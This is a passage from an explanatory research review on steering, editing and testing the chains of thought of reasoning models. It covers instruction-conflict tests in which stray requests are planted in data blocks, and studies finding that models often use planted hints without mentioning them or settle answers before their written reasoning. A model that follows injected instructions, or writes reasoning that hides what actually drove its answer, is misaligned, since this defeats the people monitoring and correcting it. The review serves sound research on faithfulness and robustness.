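Wu and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of about 500 requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a minimum length. A reply counts as correct only if it satisfies every constraint. Five of the six models were distilled from DeepSeek's larger reasoning model R1, and the sixth was QwQ-32B, from the Qwen team. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

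| IFEval accuracy (%) | Neither | Insertion | Prompt reminder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 74.3 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6 | 65.4 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.9 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 82.4 |

Insertion helped every model, by 0.6 to 8.9 percentage points. The prompt reminder also helped every model, and it helped the largest one more than insertion did. One percentage point is about five requests, so the gaps of a point or two between insertion and reminder are not strong evidence that either works better. The models date from early 2025, and the gains may be smaller for current models that make fewer such mistakes.

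The differences were larger when instructions conflicted. The SEP test uses prompts with a task block and a data block. For example, the task might be to summarise meeting notes that contain the unrelated request "Tell me what a book is primarily made of," which the model should ignore. The inserted sentence was an instruction to follow everything in the task block and nothing in the data block, and the prompt reminder was a longer version of it. Robustness is the share of 500 cases in which the reply did not answer the unrelated request.

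| SEP robustness (%) | Neither | Insertion | Prompt reminder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 62.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 50.2 | 46.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 31.4 | 36.2 | 43.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 44.8 | 53.8 | 48.0 | 57.0 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 34.2 | 52.8 | 50.4 | 65.8 |

Every model did best with the prompt reminder and insertion together. When each was used alone, insertion did at least as well as the reminder for every model except QwQ-32B, which did better with the reminder. The smallest model's high starting score probably reflects limited ability rather than good judgement. Wu and colleagues suggest that it often failed to answer the stray question because it was less capable, which counts as ignoring it.

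SEP also provides some evidence about side effects. When there was no stray question, the quality of the replies barely changed. When the researchers moved the question about books into the task block, where the model was supposed to answer it, the models answered it about as often with the inserted sentence as without it, or slightly more often, so the sentence had not simply made them less willing to answer questions about books.

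In one example, the task was to interpret a statute, and the data contained the same question about books. Without the inserted sentence, the model started on the book question, noticed the statute, wavered between the two, and answered about books. With the inserted sentence, the model noticed the book question during its reasoning, called it unrelated, and explained the statute. The insertion seems to have changed the reasoning as well as the reply.

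QwQ-32B also responded better to the prompt than to inserted text when the aim was shorter reasoning. On 500 mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues inserted "I need to solve it without thinking too much" into the reasoning, made the same request in the prompt, or did both. For R1-Qwen-32B, insertion shortened the reasoning by 23%, the prompt by 12%, and both together by 39%. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 4%, 12% and 20%. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points in each case. The better place for an instruction evidently depends on the model, though it is not clear why QwQ-32B differs.

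On a safety test, an inserted sentence raised the R1 models' refusal rate for harmful requests by more than 40 percentage points. But compliance with harmless requests that sounded dangerous fell by up to 2 points in R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Qwen-32B, and by more in R1-Qwen-7B.

Wu and colleagues inserted their sentences at the start of the reasoning because, on the safety tests, the same sentence had less effect in the middle or at the end. They suggest that reasoning becomes harder to redirect as it goes on. If a reminder worked simply by being recent, the end should have been the best place. The best place for a comma ban might be different, though, because it applies only to the final text and the model can obey it at the last moment.

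Changing "I am" to "You are" in the inserted sentence moved the safety results by less than 4 points, so the sentence apparently did not have to sound like the model's own thinking. Wu and colleagues also had a second language model revise the chain of thought, which is closer to correcting a mistake. In most cases, this worked no better than inserting the prepared sentence, and it took more computing power.

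### What attention can explain

A language model uses attention to weigh earlier word-pieces when it computes the next one. Wu and colleagues compared attention in two runs of R1-Qwen-14B on a single request, with a short safety instruction at the end of the prompt in one run and at the start of the reasoning in the other. As the reasoning continued, the model's final layer gave the instruction much more attention when it was in the reasoning than when it was in the prompt. They conclude that a model attends mostly to its own reasoning while it reasons, which leaves little weight for instructions in the prompt.

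This plausibly explains why the same words can have more effect inside the chain of thought. However, the evidence comes from one request and one layer, and the two runs produced texts of very different lengths. The run with the prompt instruction contained long working, while the run with the insertion had three sentences of reasoning, including the inserted one. An instruction that makes up a third of a short text may well receive more attention than the same instruction before a long one, whether or not it caused the change.

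High attention to a sentence also does not prove that it influenced the output. A better test would be to block the model's attention to the sentence about commas and see whether the commas come back. The explanation also does not account for QwQ-32B, which responded better to the prompt on SEP. QwQ-32B may attend more to the prompt while reasoning, but nobody measured that in this comparison.

### Pausing the model for feedback

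A sentence written in advance can't be tailored to what the model has just written. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Think-with-Me, which pauses the model so that an evaluator can read its reasoning and comment on it. If the model drafts "museum, lunch", writes "Wait" and stops, the evaluator could point out that the draft contains a comma.

The pauses come at words such as "wait" and "but". Wang and colleagues found that these words usually open a new check or a new line of thought. Continuing after one of them helped if the model had not yet found the right answer, but tended to hurt if it had. The evaluator, which can be a person or another language model, therefore judges whether the reasoning so far is sound and whether it has reached an answer. Based on that judgment, the evaluator gives feedback to stop, continue, repair the reasoning or try another approach.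 A program inserts the feedback between special tags, and the model resumes. After about ten rounds, the program ends the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter R1 model to work this way. For each mathematics problem in training, the model wrote eight solutions, pausing for feedback in each one. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores the solutions and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The score is

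reward = correctness + format + length

The reward is the sum of three terms. A correct answer earns 1 point, and feedback in the right place and format earns another. The length term runs from 0.5 for the shortest solution in the group to −0.5 for the longest, but a wrong answer gets no bonus for being short. No term rewards the model for following the feedback, so it learns to do so only to the extent that this leads to short, correct solutions. It could also learn to ignore bad advice.

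When a language model was the evaluator and text length was limited, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 84.1% to 90.6%, and the reasoning became 42% shorter. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 73.9%, compared with 66.7% for the much larger QwQ-32B. The reduction in length on AIME is less certain, because the paper gives the average as 1,183 tokens in one place and 1,998 in another, which is either 65% or 41% below the original model's 3,375.

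Most of the AIME gain depended on training. The same kind of feedback lowered the untrained model's score from 40.0% to 33.8%. Timing also mattered. Pausing after every 256 word-pieces gave only 38.3%, probably because the evaluator often had to judge half-finished steps. The evaluator scored only 16.7% on AIME by itself, so it was not simply supplying answers it already knew. But none of the main comparisons includes the fully trained model without feedback, so it is hard to say how much the feedback contributed after training.

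Five computer science students also acted as evaluators on smaller samples. On AIME 2024, their feedback raised accuracy from 44.4% to 61.6%, compared with 65.6% for the language model. They wrote far less than it did, usually a few dozen word-pieces per problem. (What happens when users rewrite the reasoning themselves is a separate matter.)

### Choosing between continuations

In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) redirect a model's reasoning without training it. They insert the opening words of a step and let the model complete it. For example, "Okay, moving on" encourages the model to make progress, and "Putting it together" encourages it to summarise.

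The method considers an intervention at each paragraph break, but only acts if the model is uncertain how to begin the next step. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible next piece. Using logarithms to base 2, two equally likely pieces give an entropy of 1. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.08. When entropy is high, the model writes several versions of the next step, including the one it would have written without help. A program then chooses between them using two scores. One is higher when the model finds the wording more predictable. The other is higher when the predictions change more between the model's early layers and its last, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign of deeper reasoning.

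| Average over six tests | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length after, as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-14B | 71.1% | 72.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5% | 75.8% | 50.2% |

Halving the reasoning without losing accuracy is a good result, especially as the tests included hard science and mathematics questions. The choice between continuations seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues inserted phrases in a fixed pattern, accuracy fell on difficult problems. Adding a phrase that prompted Qwen3-8B to give its final answer cut the reasoning to 33.0% of its original length but reduced average accuracy to 71.0%.

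These figures measure whether the model reached the right answer in fewer words, which is not quite the same as measuring steering. A person can choose which phrases are available, but the program selects which continuation to keep, partly based on the probability the model assigns to it. If someone added "Let me remove the commas" to the list, the program could still discard it. Thinking Intervention at least keeps the sentence in the chain of thought.

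### How much depends on the reasoning channel?

On both IFEval and SEP, putting a reminder in the prompt achieved about four-fifths of the gain from inserting one into the chain of thought. Averaged over the six models, insertion raised IFEval accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and the prompt reminder raised it by 3.9. On SEP, insertion raised robustness by 10.0 points and the prompt reminder raised it by 8.2.

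Putting the reminder in both the prompt and the reasoning raised IFEval accuracy by only 5.7 points, but on SEP the combined gain was 18.2, the sum of the two separate gains. This may mean that the reasoning channel adds something the prompt cannot, or that models ignore stray instructions more reliably when reminded twice. Wu and colleagues did not test putting the reminder in the prompt twice, which would distinguish between these explanations.

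Users can often influence a model's reasoning only through the prompt. Wu and colleagues note that most providers of closed models do not let users write into the reasoning, and that allowing it could create security risks. Users can put instructions about the reasoning itself in the prompt, and developers can train models to follow them. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives these instructions in a separate block of "thinking guidelines". One instruction is to put a draft answer between two tags while reasoning.

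A reminder about commas agrees with the user's request, so it cannot show whether the model follows the prompt or the reasoning when they conflict. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this by pairing the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, where the model had chosen a different action. The model then had to choose immediately. With 90% of the reasoning inserted, the model preferred the reasoning's action in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of pairs in which the prompt and the reasoning led to the same action. Even with the first 10% inserted, the model gave the reasoning's action an average probability of about 0.6 or more, and the prompt's action less than 0.17.

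Text inserted into a model's reasoning therefore appears to influence its choice considerably when the text is a substantial piece of reasoning, but to have only a modest advantage over the prompt when it is a one-line reminder. However, a passage transplanted from another decision can bring in facts from that decision as well as an argument, and a model free to continue reasoning might have noticed that the passage did not fit the question.

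## Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

A question can affect a model's answer in two ways. It shapes the reasoning the model writes, which then shapes the answer; this is called the mediated, or indirect, effect. The model can also attend to the question while it writes the answer, so the question can have a direct effect that bypasses the written reasoning. Editing the reasoning changes only the mediated effect.

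### Measuring the two effects

Suppose a quiz question has five options and a model picks B in 20% of attempts. When someone adds "I think it's B" to the question, the model picks B in 60% of attempts. To measure how much of this rise came from changes in the reasoning, a researcher keeps the hint but swaps in reasoning that the model wrote without it. The model then picks B in 50% of attempts. So 30 of the 40 points arise without any change to the written reasoning, and the other 10 depend on how the hint changed it.

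Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measure the effects of hints with two formulas:

direct effect = E [ p(x_h, c) − p(x, c) ]

indirect effect = E [ p(x, c_h) − p(x, c) ]

Here x is the question and x_h is the question with the hint. The model wrote the reasoning c when given x, and c_h when given x_h. The probability of the hinted answer is p, and E is the average over questions.

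In the quiz example, the first formula gives 50 − 20 = 30 points. The second does not have to give the remaining 10, because it tests the hinted reasoning on the question without the hint. Suppose the model picks B in 45% of attempts in that case:

| Chance of answering B | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 20% | 45% |
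| Question with the hint | 50% | 60% |

The indirect effect is now 25 points, and the two effects add up to 55 points instead of 40. They overlap because either the hint or the hinted reasoning is often enough on its own to make the model choose B. The bottom row applies to a person who edits the reasoning without changing the question, and in that row the reasoning makes a difference of only 10 points.

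Some researchers define faithfulness by these paths. *CASE* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning more faithful, requires the instruction to influence the answer only through the chain of thought, so the direct effect must be zero. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) lists three properties: the reasoning should determine the answer, it should contain everything in the prompt that matters to the answer, and disturbing it should change the answer.

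A direct effect of zero is not always desirable, though, because a model that goes back to the question can catch a mistake in the written reasoning, as in the parcel example.

### Four tests

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and throws away 7 broken ones. A model writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 29" and answers 29. Researchers could test its reasoning in four ways:

- **Cut the reasoning short.** They stop the model after "3 × 12 = 36" and ask for the answer. If it still answers 29, it did not need to write the second step.
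- **Insert an error.** They change 36 to 46 and let the model continue. If it answers 39, it used the number in the text. If it answers 29, it either ignored the error or corrected it.
- **Paraphrase.** They change the first step to "three dozen pens make 36". If the answer changes, it depended on something about the wording other than its meaning.
- **Plant a hint.** They add "I think the answer is 31" to the question. If the model switches to 31, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

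Reading the reasoning cannot replace these tests. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a chain of reasoning can be correct and consistent with its answer even when the model did not use it to produce that answer.

The tests also measure different things. Cutting, corrupting or rewording the text tests whether the answer depends on it, while planting a hint tests whether the text reports an influence the researchers know about. A chain of thought can fail the hint test and still control the answer. For instance, the hint might lead the model to write a bad argument for the hinted answer, without mentioning the hint, and then follow that argument.

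Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for this research. Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers by adding features to the prompts, and the models wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention those features. Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied by model and task.

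### Do models admit to using a hint?

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. The same paper describes Young's 2026 evaluation of 12 open models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. Scores vary so widely that one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

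Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They hinted at an answer by attributing it to a Stanford professor, putting it in the prompt's metadata, or marking it with black squares. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time in every setting. With two larger models, the rate was as low as 65% on one dataset. These rates are rough because the language model that checked for mentions found only 31% of those the researchers found by hand, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real.

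They then tested whether reasoning that omitted the hint still affected the answer. Replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one of the small models. The professor hint had an indirect effect in all three small models, so it acted partly through text that never mentioned it. The metadata hint, which gave the answer away, mostly affected the answer directly, while the black squares acted mostly through the reasoning.

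Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they sampled 16 chains per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor reached about 90% for one model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 16 independent chains would reach 89% even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor. A user normally reads only one chain, which would usually not mention the professor.

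For steering, a hint's indirect effect on the answer, through the written reasoning, matters more than whether the reasoning mentions the hint. A user could weaken a bad argument in the reasoning without knowing that a hint had prompted it, but the hint would remain in the question and could still affect the answer directly.

### Disturbing the reasoning of nine models

Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole chain of thought. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disrupted it partway through to see what would happen. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems that every model had solved.

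For each problem, the researchers stopped the model's own chain of thought 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes to it, and had the same model continue from there eight times. A model counted as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. This produced 168,000 continuations per model, or about 1.5 million in total.

The table lists the changes and their average effect on reasoning length in the smallest model and one of the largest.

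| Change | Length, R1-Qwen-1.5B | Length, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | +14% | +8% |
| Paraphrase all the reasoning so far | −37% | −44% |
| Replace the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +167% |
| Scatter random characters through the last step | +111% | +6% |
| Add a wrong step | +32% | +16% |
| Add an invented mathematical fact | +66% | +18% |
| Replace the last step with the start of unrelated reasoning | +146% | +35% |

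The models nearly always recovered. The smallest model did worst, and early changes to the chain did more harm than late ones. The results were similar on 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. On the logic problems, the researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B still answered correctly 99.1% of the time after five wrong steps, while R1-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one to 45.6% after five.

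In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. (The number is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.) When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. When they inserted a paragraph about the abolition of slavery, the model wrote that the paragraph had nothing to do with two-digit numbers.

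Such expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. They made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning, rose sharply after most of the changes, and returned to normal within about five sentences. In a separate test on the logic problems, researchers inserted unrelated reasoning early in the chain. Adding the word "Wait" after it raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points on average. Adding "Wait" after an inserted wrong step raised the rate by less than 1 point, perhaps because the models usually recovered without it.

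Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Although it was meant to preserve the meaning, it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. The paraphrased text contained about half the usual amount of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Reasoning became shorter in seven of the nine models and longer in the other two. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that removing the doubt also removed a means of catching errors.

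This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is slightly unfair to paraphrasing because the paraphrase rewrote everything up to the stopping point, whereas the other changes affected or added only one step. A few paraphrases may also have introduced mistakes. A language model compared 100 of the mathematics chains with their paraphrases and judged 93 to be equivalent. Still, anyone who tidies up a model's reasoning before letting it continue should probably leave the hesitations in.

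### What recovery does not show

Because the models had already solved all 600 problems, the experiment shows that they can resist false steps when they are able to find the answer, not that they ignore true corrections. A model can reject a false step by checking it against the problem, but a true correction would pass that check because it conflicts only with the model's earlier mistake.

A model could do well in this experiment by checking every inserted step or by ignoring them all, but only a model that checks would accept a true correction. We have a little evidence that these models check. When the researchers inserted a correct step written by another model, the 14-billion-parameter model paused, tried an example and accepted the step. But that step agreed with the reasoning the model was already following. A better test would use problems that a model gets wrong, replace its first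 mistake with the correct step, and count how often the final answer becomes right.

Recovery also does not show that the text is irrelevant. A model that writes "Wait, no" and reworks the problem may base its answer entirely on the new reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers swapped models 30% of the way through the chain. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued the smallest model's reasoning. The smallest model recovered in 67.1% of cases when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, barely more than the 65.3% when it continued its own. The first 30% of the text evidently mattered much less than which model wrote the rest.

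### Answers that come before the reasoning

Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after its answer is effectively settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for it in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought: applying a probe to the model's activations, forcing the model to answer immediately with a prompt, and having a second language model judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

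On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much closer to chance and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's rate of improvement differed from the text reader's by 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

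When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident, they cut up to 80% of the text on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on the recall questions was thus unnecessary. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, however, the probe started near chance even on the recall questions, so a weak model may need written reasoning for a question that a strong model can answer without it.

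However, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may detect the option a model is about to mention instead of the one it will choose. They used artificial puzzles in which a model named a wrong option before the right one, and trained probes on its activations just before the wrong option appeared. The probes identified the next option mentioned 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

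With a different model, task and probe, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was instead the easier of the two to read. So their warning does not overturn the results for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, which also rest on forced answers. The model actually writes a forced answer, but this shows only what it would answer if it stopped there, and further reasoning might still change that answer.

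### Steps that never reach the page

A model can also compute intermediate steps without writing them down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes a way to find some of these steps in Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the method finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to use that word now or later. If the activations point strongly in the direction for "spider", the model could readily say "spider", even if it never does.

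In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the method found it in the activations. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

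The visible text can even be unrelated to the problem the model is solving. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its activations.

A person who reads only the text cannot correct the "spider" step because it isn't written there. The method can reveal some of these unwritten steps, but in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word-piece in the model's vocabulary. The researchers consider it an approximate and incomplete picture of what the model can report.

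### When does the text carry the computation?

A language model uses a fixed number of layers for each word-piece it writes, which limits how many steps that build on one another it can do in one pass. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without written working, 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively deeper layers. A much longer calculation should need more layers than the model has. If the model writes down 21, it can use that result as input for the next word-piece. When a task needs more steps than the model can do without writing, the computation should therefore rely on the written steps.

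The July 2026 work provides some support for this. When the researchers suppressed the most active directions in Sonnet 4.5, its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether the written reasoning determines the answer by inserting errors into it. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved, changed one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer. Jia and Mu treat a wrong answer as a sign that the model followed the error.

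| Inserted error | School word problems | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

On the school problems, the model usually continued with the right numbers without mentioning the error. On the harder arithmetic, it usually used the wrong number, and the size of the change made little difference. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed the same contrast, following the error in about 12% of cases on the school problems and 78% on the harder arithmetic. Across all the tasks, Gemma followed errors in 19.7% of cases with one or two steps left and 41.0% with nine or more.

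These results fit the claim, but they do not isolate the number of steps. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by how often the model got a task right, and a task can be hard for reasons other than its number of steps, such as obscure facts. A cleaner test would use sums of the same kind with two, five and ten steps. The automatic labels also overstated the effect on a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks. In a random sample from that set, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the labels. That was still higher than the 15% they found on a general knowledge test, and they found no such cases on the school problems.

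Reasoning models are the main complication. A 7-billion-parameter R1 model followed errors in only 2.7% to 16.8% of cases, depending on the task, though it followed them most often on the tasks it found hardest. However, Jia and Mu changed steps that the model wrote after its thinking section, so it may still have had an intact chain of thought to rely on. Von Recum and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem, and their models recovered from almost every change on competition problems. Those problems presumably needed written working. Difficulty alone therefore does not make a model follow an error, because a model that needs the text can still check its steps and reject a bad one.

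A correct answer does not show that the written reasoning determined it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets. A step's position is a better indicator of its influence, although readers can easily misjudge which later steps depend on it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that further steps had little or no useful influence on the answer after a certain point, mostly 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. Gemma followed 33.5% of the errors that Jia and Mu inserted a quarter of the way through, compared with 22.5% of those inserted three-quarters of the way through. Wu and colleagues got the largest effect on safety by inserting their sentences at the start. Early changes had more influence in all of these experiments, even though they left the model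 more steps in which to detect a mistake.

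## What happens when users can edit the reasoning or the plan?

Researchers and their programs made most of the edits described so far. Ordinary users have to find the mistake themselves, decide whether it is worth fixing and work out what to write instead.

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) gave users an early way to edit a model's intermediate work. It split a task into small steps and ran a language model separately on each, passing the output of one step to the next. In the main example, someone wants to make blunt feedback on a presentation friendlier and more useful. The first step lists the problems, such as too many words on the slides. The second suggests remedies for each problem, and the third combines everything into a friendly paragraph. Between steps, the user can delete a poor suggestion or add a better one, and the last step then works from the edited list. Users can also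 change the instructions for a step or rearrange the chain.

Twenty people tried both the chain and an ordinary interface with the same model. The chain gave better results about 82% of the time, and participants found it more transparent and easier to control. Some tested single steps to find out where an error came from. But unlike the ordinary interface, the chain both gave the model smaller tasks and let people edit the results, and the smaller tasks might have helped even without the editing. The study also predates ChatGPT, and a current model could probably rewrite the feedback well in one go.

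### A chain of thought as a tree

A reasoning model's chain of thought is harder to edit than a three-step chain because it is long and has no clear divisions. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a prototype called Hippo that turns the chain of thought into a tree of topics. If a user asks where to go for spring break, one branch might cover beaches and another the budget. The user can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part of the tree.

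DeepSeek-R1 writes the reasoning, and a second model, GPT-4o, sorts it into topics. GPT-4o also flags places where the user may have information that R1 lacks, such as their budget, and Hippo pauses there for a reply. When the user has finished, Hippo puts the edited reasoning back into the thinking section and has R1 write a new answer.

Sixteen people used Hippo for one everyday dilemma and a baseline for another. One dilemma was whether to take over the finances of parents whose memory is failing. The baseline showed the reasoning as ordinary text, which participants could also edit. This makes the comparison more informative than the one in *CogInstrument* (2026), a 12-person study that compared a similar tool for planning with plain chat.

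| Average rating (1 to 7) | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Clear layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Would use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
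| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two interfaces were equal. With nine ratings, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, and only the first two ratings meet that threshold. So there is fairly good evidence that people felt more in control, but much weaker evidence that they were happier with the answers. However, a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement in satisfaction.

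The dilemmas had no correct answer, so the study could not show whether the answers were more accurate, and Pang and colleagues do not claim that they were.

Participants steered the model mostly by responding to the flagged questions. All of them did this, but they rarely edited other parts of the tree while it was growing. In the plain-text baseline, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions. One participant said of the baseline, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Another used a flagged question to explain that a friend tended to gaslight people, and was pleased when the answer took this into account. This added information about the user's situation rather than correcting the reasoning, and it might have worked just as well in the prompt.

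### Correcting a step and starting again

In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied problems with correct answers. They wanted to avoid the familiar experience of pointing out a model's error, getting an apology, and then seeing the same error again.

Suppose a model is solving the earlier problem about 3 boxes of 12 pens, of which 7 are broken. It writes "3 × 12 = 46", then "46 − 7 = 39", and answers 39. The user changes 46 to 36, and the system does the following:

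1. It compares the two versions to find the change, much like the track-changes feature in a word processor.
2. It shortens the text before the edit by removing stock phrases, and hides the numbers there so that the model is less likely to repeat a memorised solution.
3. It puts the edited text in bold.
4. It deletes the text after the edit, including "46 − 7 = 39", but keeps any section headings.
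5. It adds what remains to the original question. Another language model usually condenses this into a clearer hint first.

The model then solves the problem again from this new prompt, whereas with Thinking Intervention it would resume its original reasoning. Zhou and colleagues chose to restart because a model that sees nearly the same text again may repeat its mistakes. Restarting also lets the method work with models whose reasoning users can read but not edit. But this is closer to writing a well-organised prompt than to editing the model's reasoning, so a successful correction is only weak evidence that the original reasoning determined the original answer.

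Step 4 is also rather crude, because it deletes later steps even if they don't depend on the edited one. If the model had correctly calculated the price of a pen in a later step, that calculation would be lost too. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes self-contained steps with links between those that depend on one another, so that a system could delete only the affected steps.

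The correction rate is the share of corrections after which the model gets the targeted step right. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with sending a follow-up message in the chat:

| Correction rate | Follow-up message | Deep Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 70.9% | 83.5% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of more than 25%. The gains in the table are 11 to 13 percentage points, or 14% to 18% in relative terms. The gains were larger on the paper's own collection of 20,000 hard science and mathematics questions. The main model, from the Qwen family, initially solved 54.2% of these. One round of chat raised this to 65.2%, repairing about 24% of the failures, while one round of editing raised it to 74.9%, repairing about 45%. In a different comparison, the advantage over another step-by-step interactive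 method was much smaller, at 96.8% against 96.1% after five rounds.

Editing also used about 40% fewer tokens than the chat method, counting what the model read and wrote. The chat method re-sent the whole conversation every time, so a system that compressed old messages would narrow the gap. The count excludes questions that were still unsolved.

In most of these tests, a program called QAgent made the edits instead of a person. It compared the model's work with a reference solution, used a language model to judge the work, and generated the corrections. QAgent therefore had the correct answers, much like the perfect expert in the concept bottleneck experiments. Its published pseudocode shows it adding written feedback to the question, but not how it edits a step.

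The researchers compared QAgent with university students on 200 hard problems that the model had failed. Within four rounds, the students led the model to a correct solution on 172 problems and QAgent did so on 150. In a separate check of 100 questions from each of four subjects, the automatic judge caught about 90% to 96% of the errors that people had confirmed. So the simulation seems reasonable for well-educated users who can follow the problem, but we can't learn much from it about people who ask the model because they can't follow it.

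Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may also follow a wrong correction and then justify it. When von Recum and colleagues slipped false steps into models' reasoning, the models often rejected them, but an edit in bold, presented as the user's correction, may be harder to reject.

### Changing course mid-response

Commercial products have adopted a simpler form of steering. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it said the model would outline its approach to long, complex queries and let users add instructions or redirect it while it worked. The feature was first available on the ChatGPT website and in the Android app. The announcement doesn't mention rewriting the plan itself, so the plan mainly helps users notice early when the model is heading in the wrong direction.

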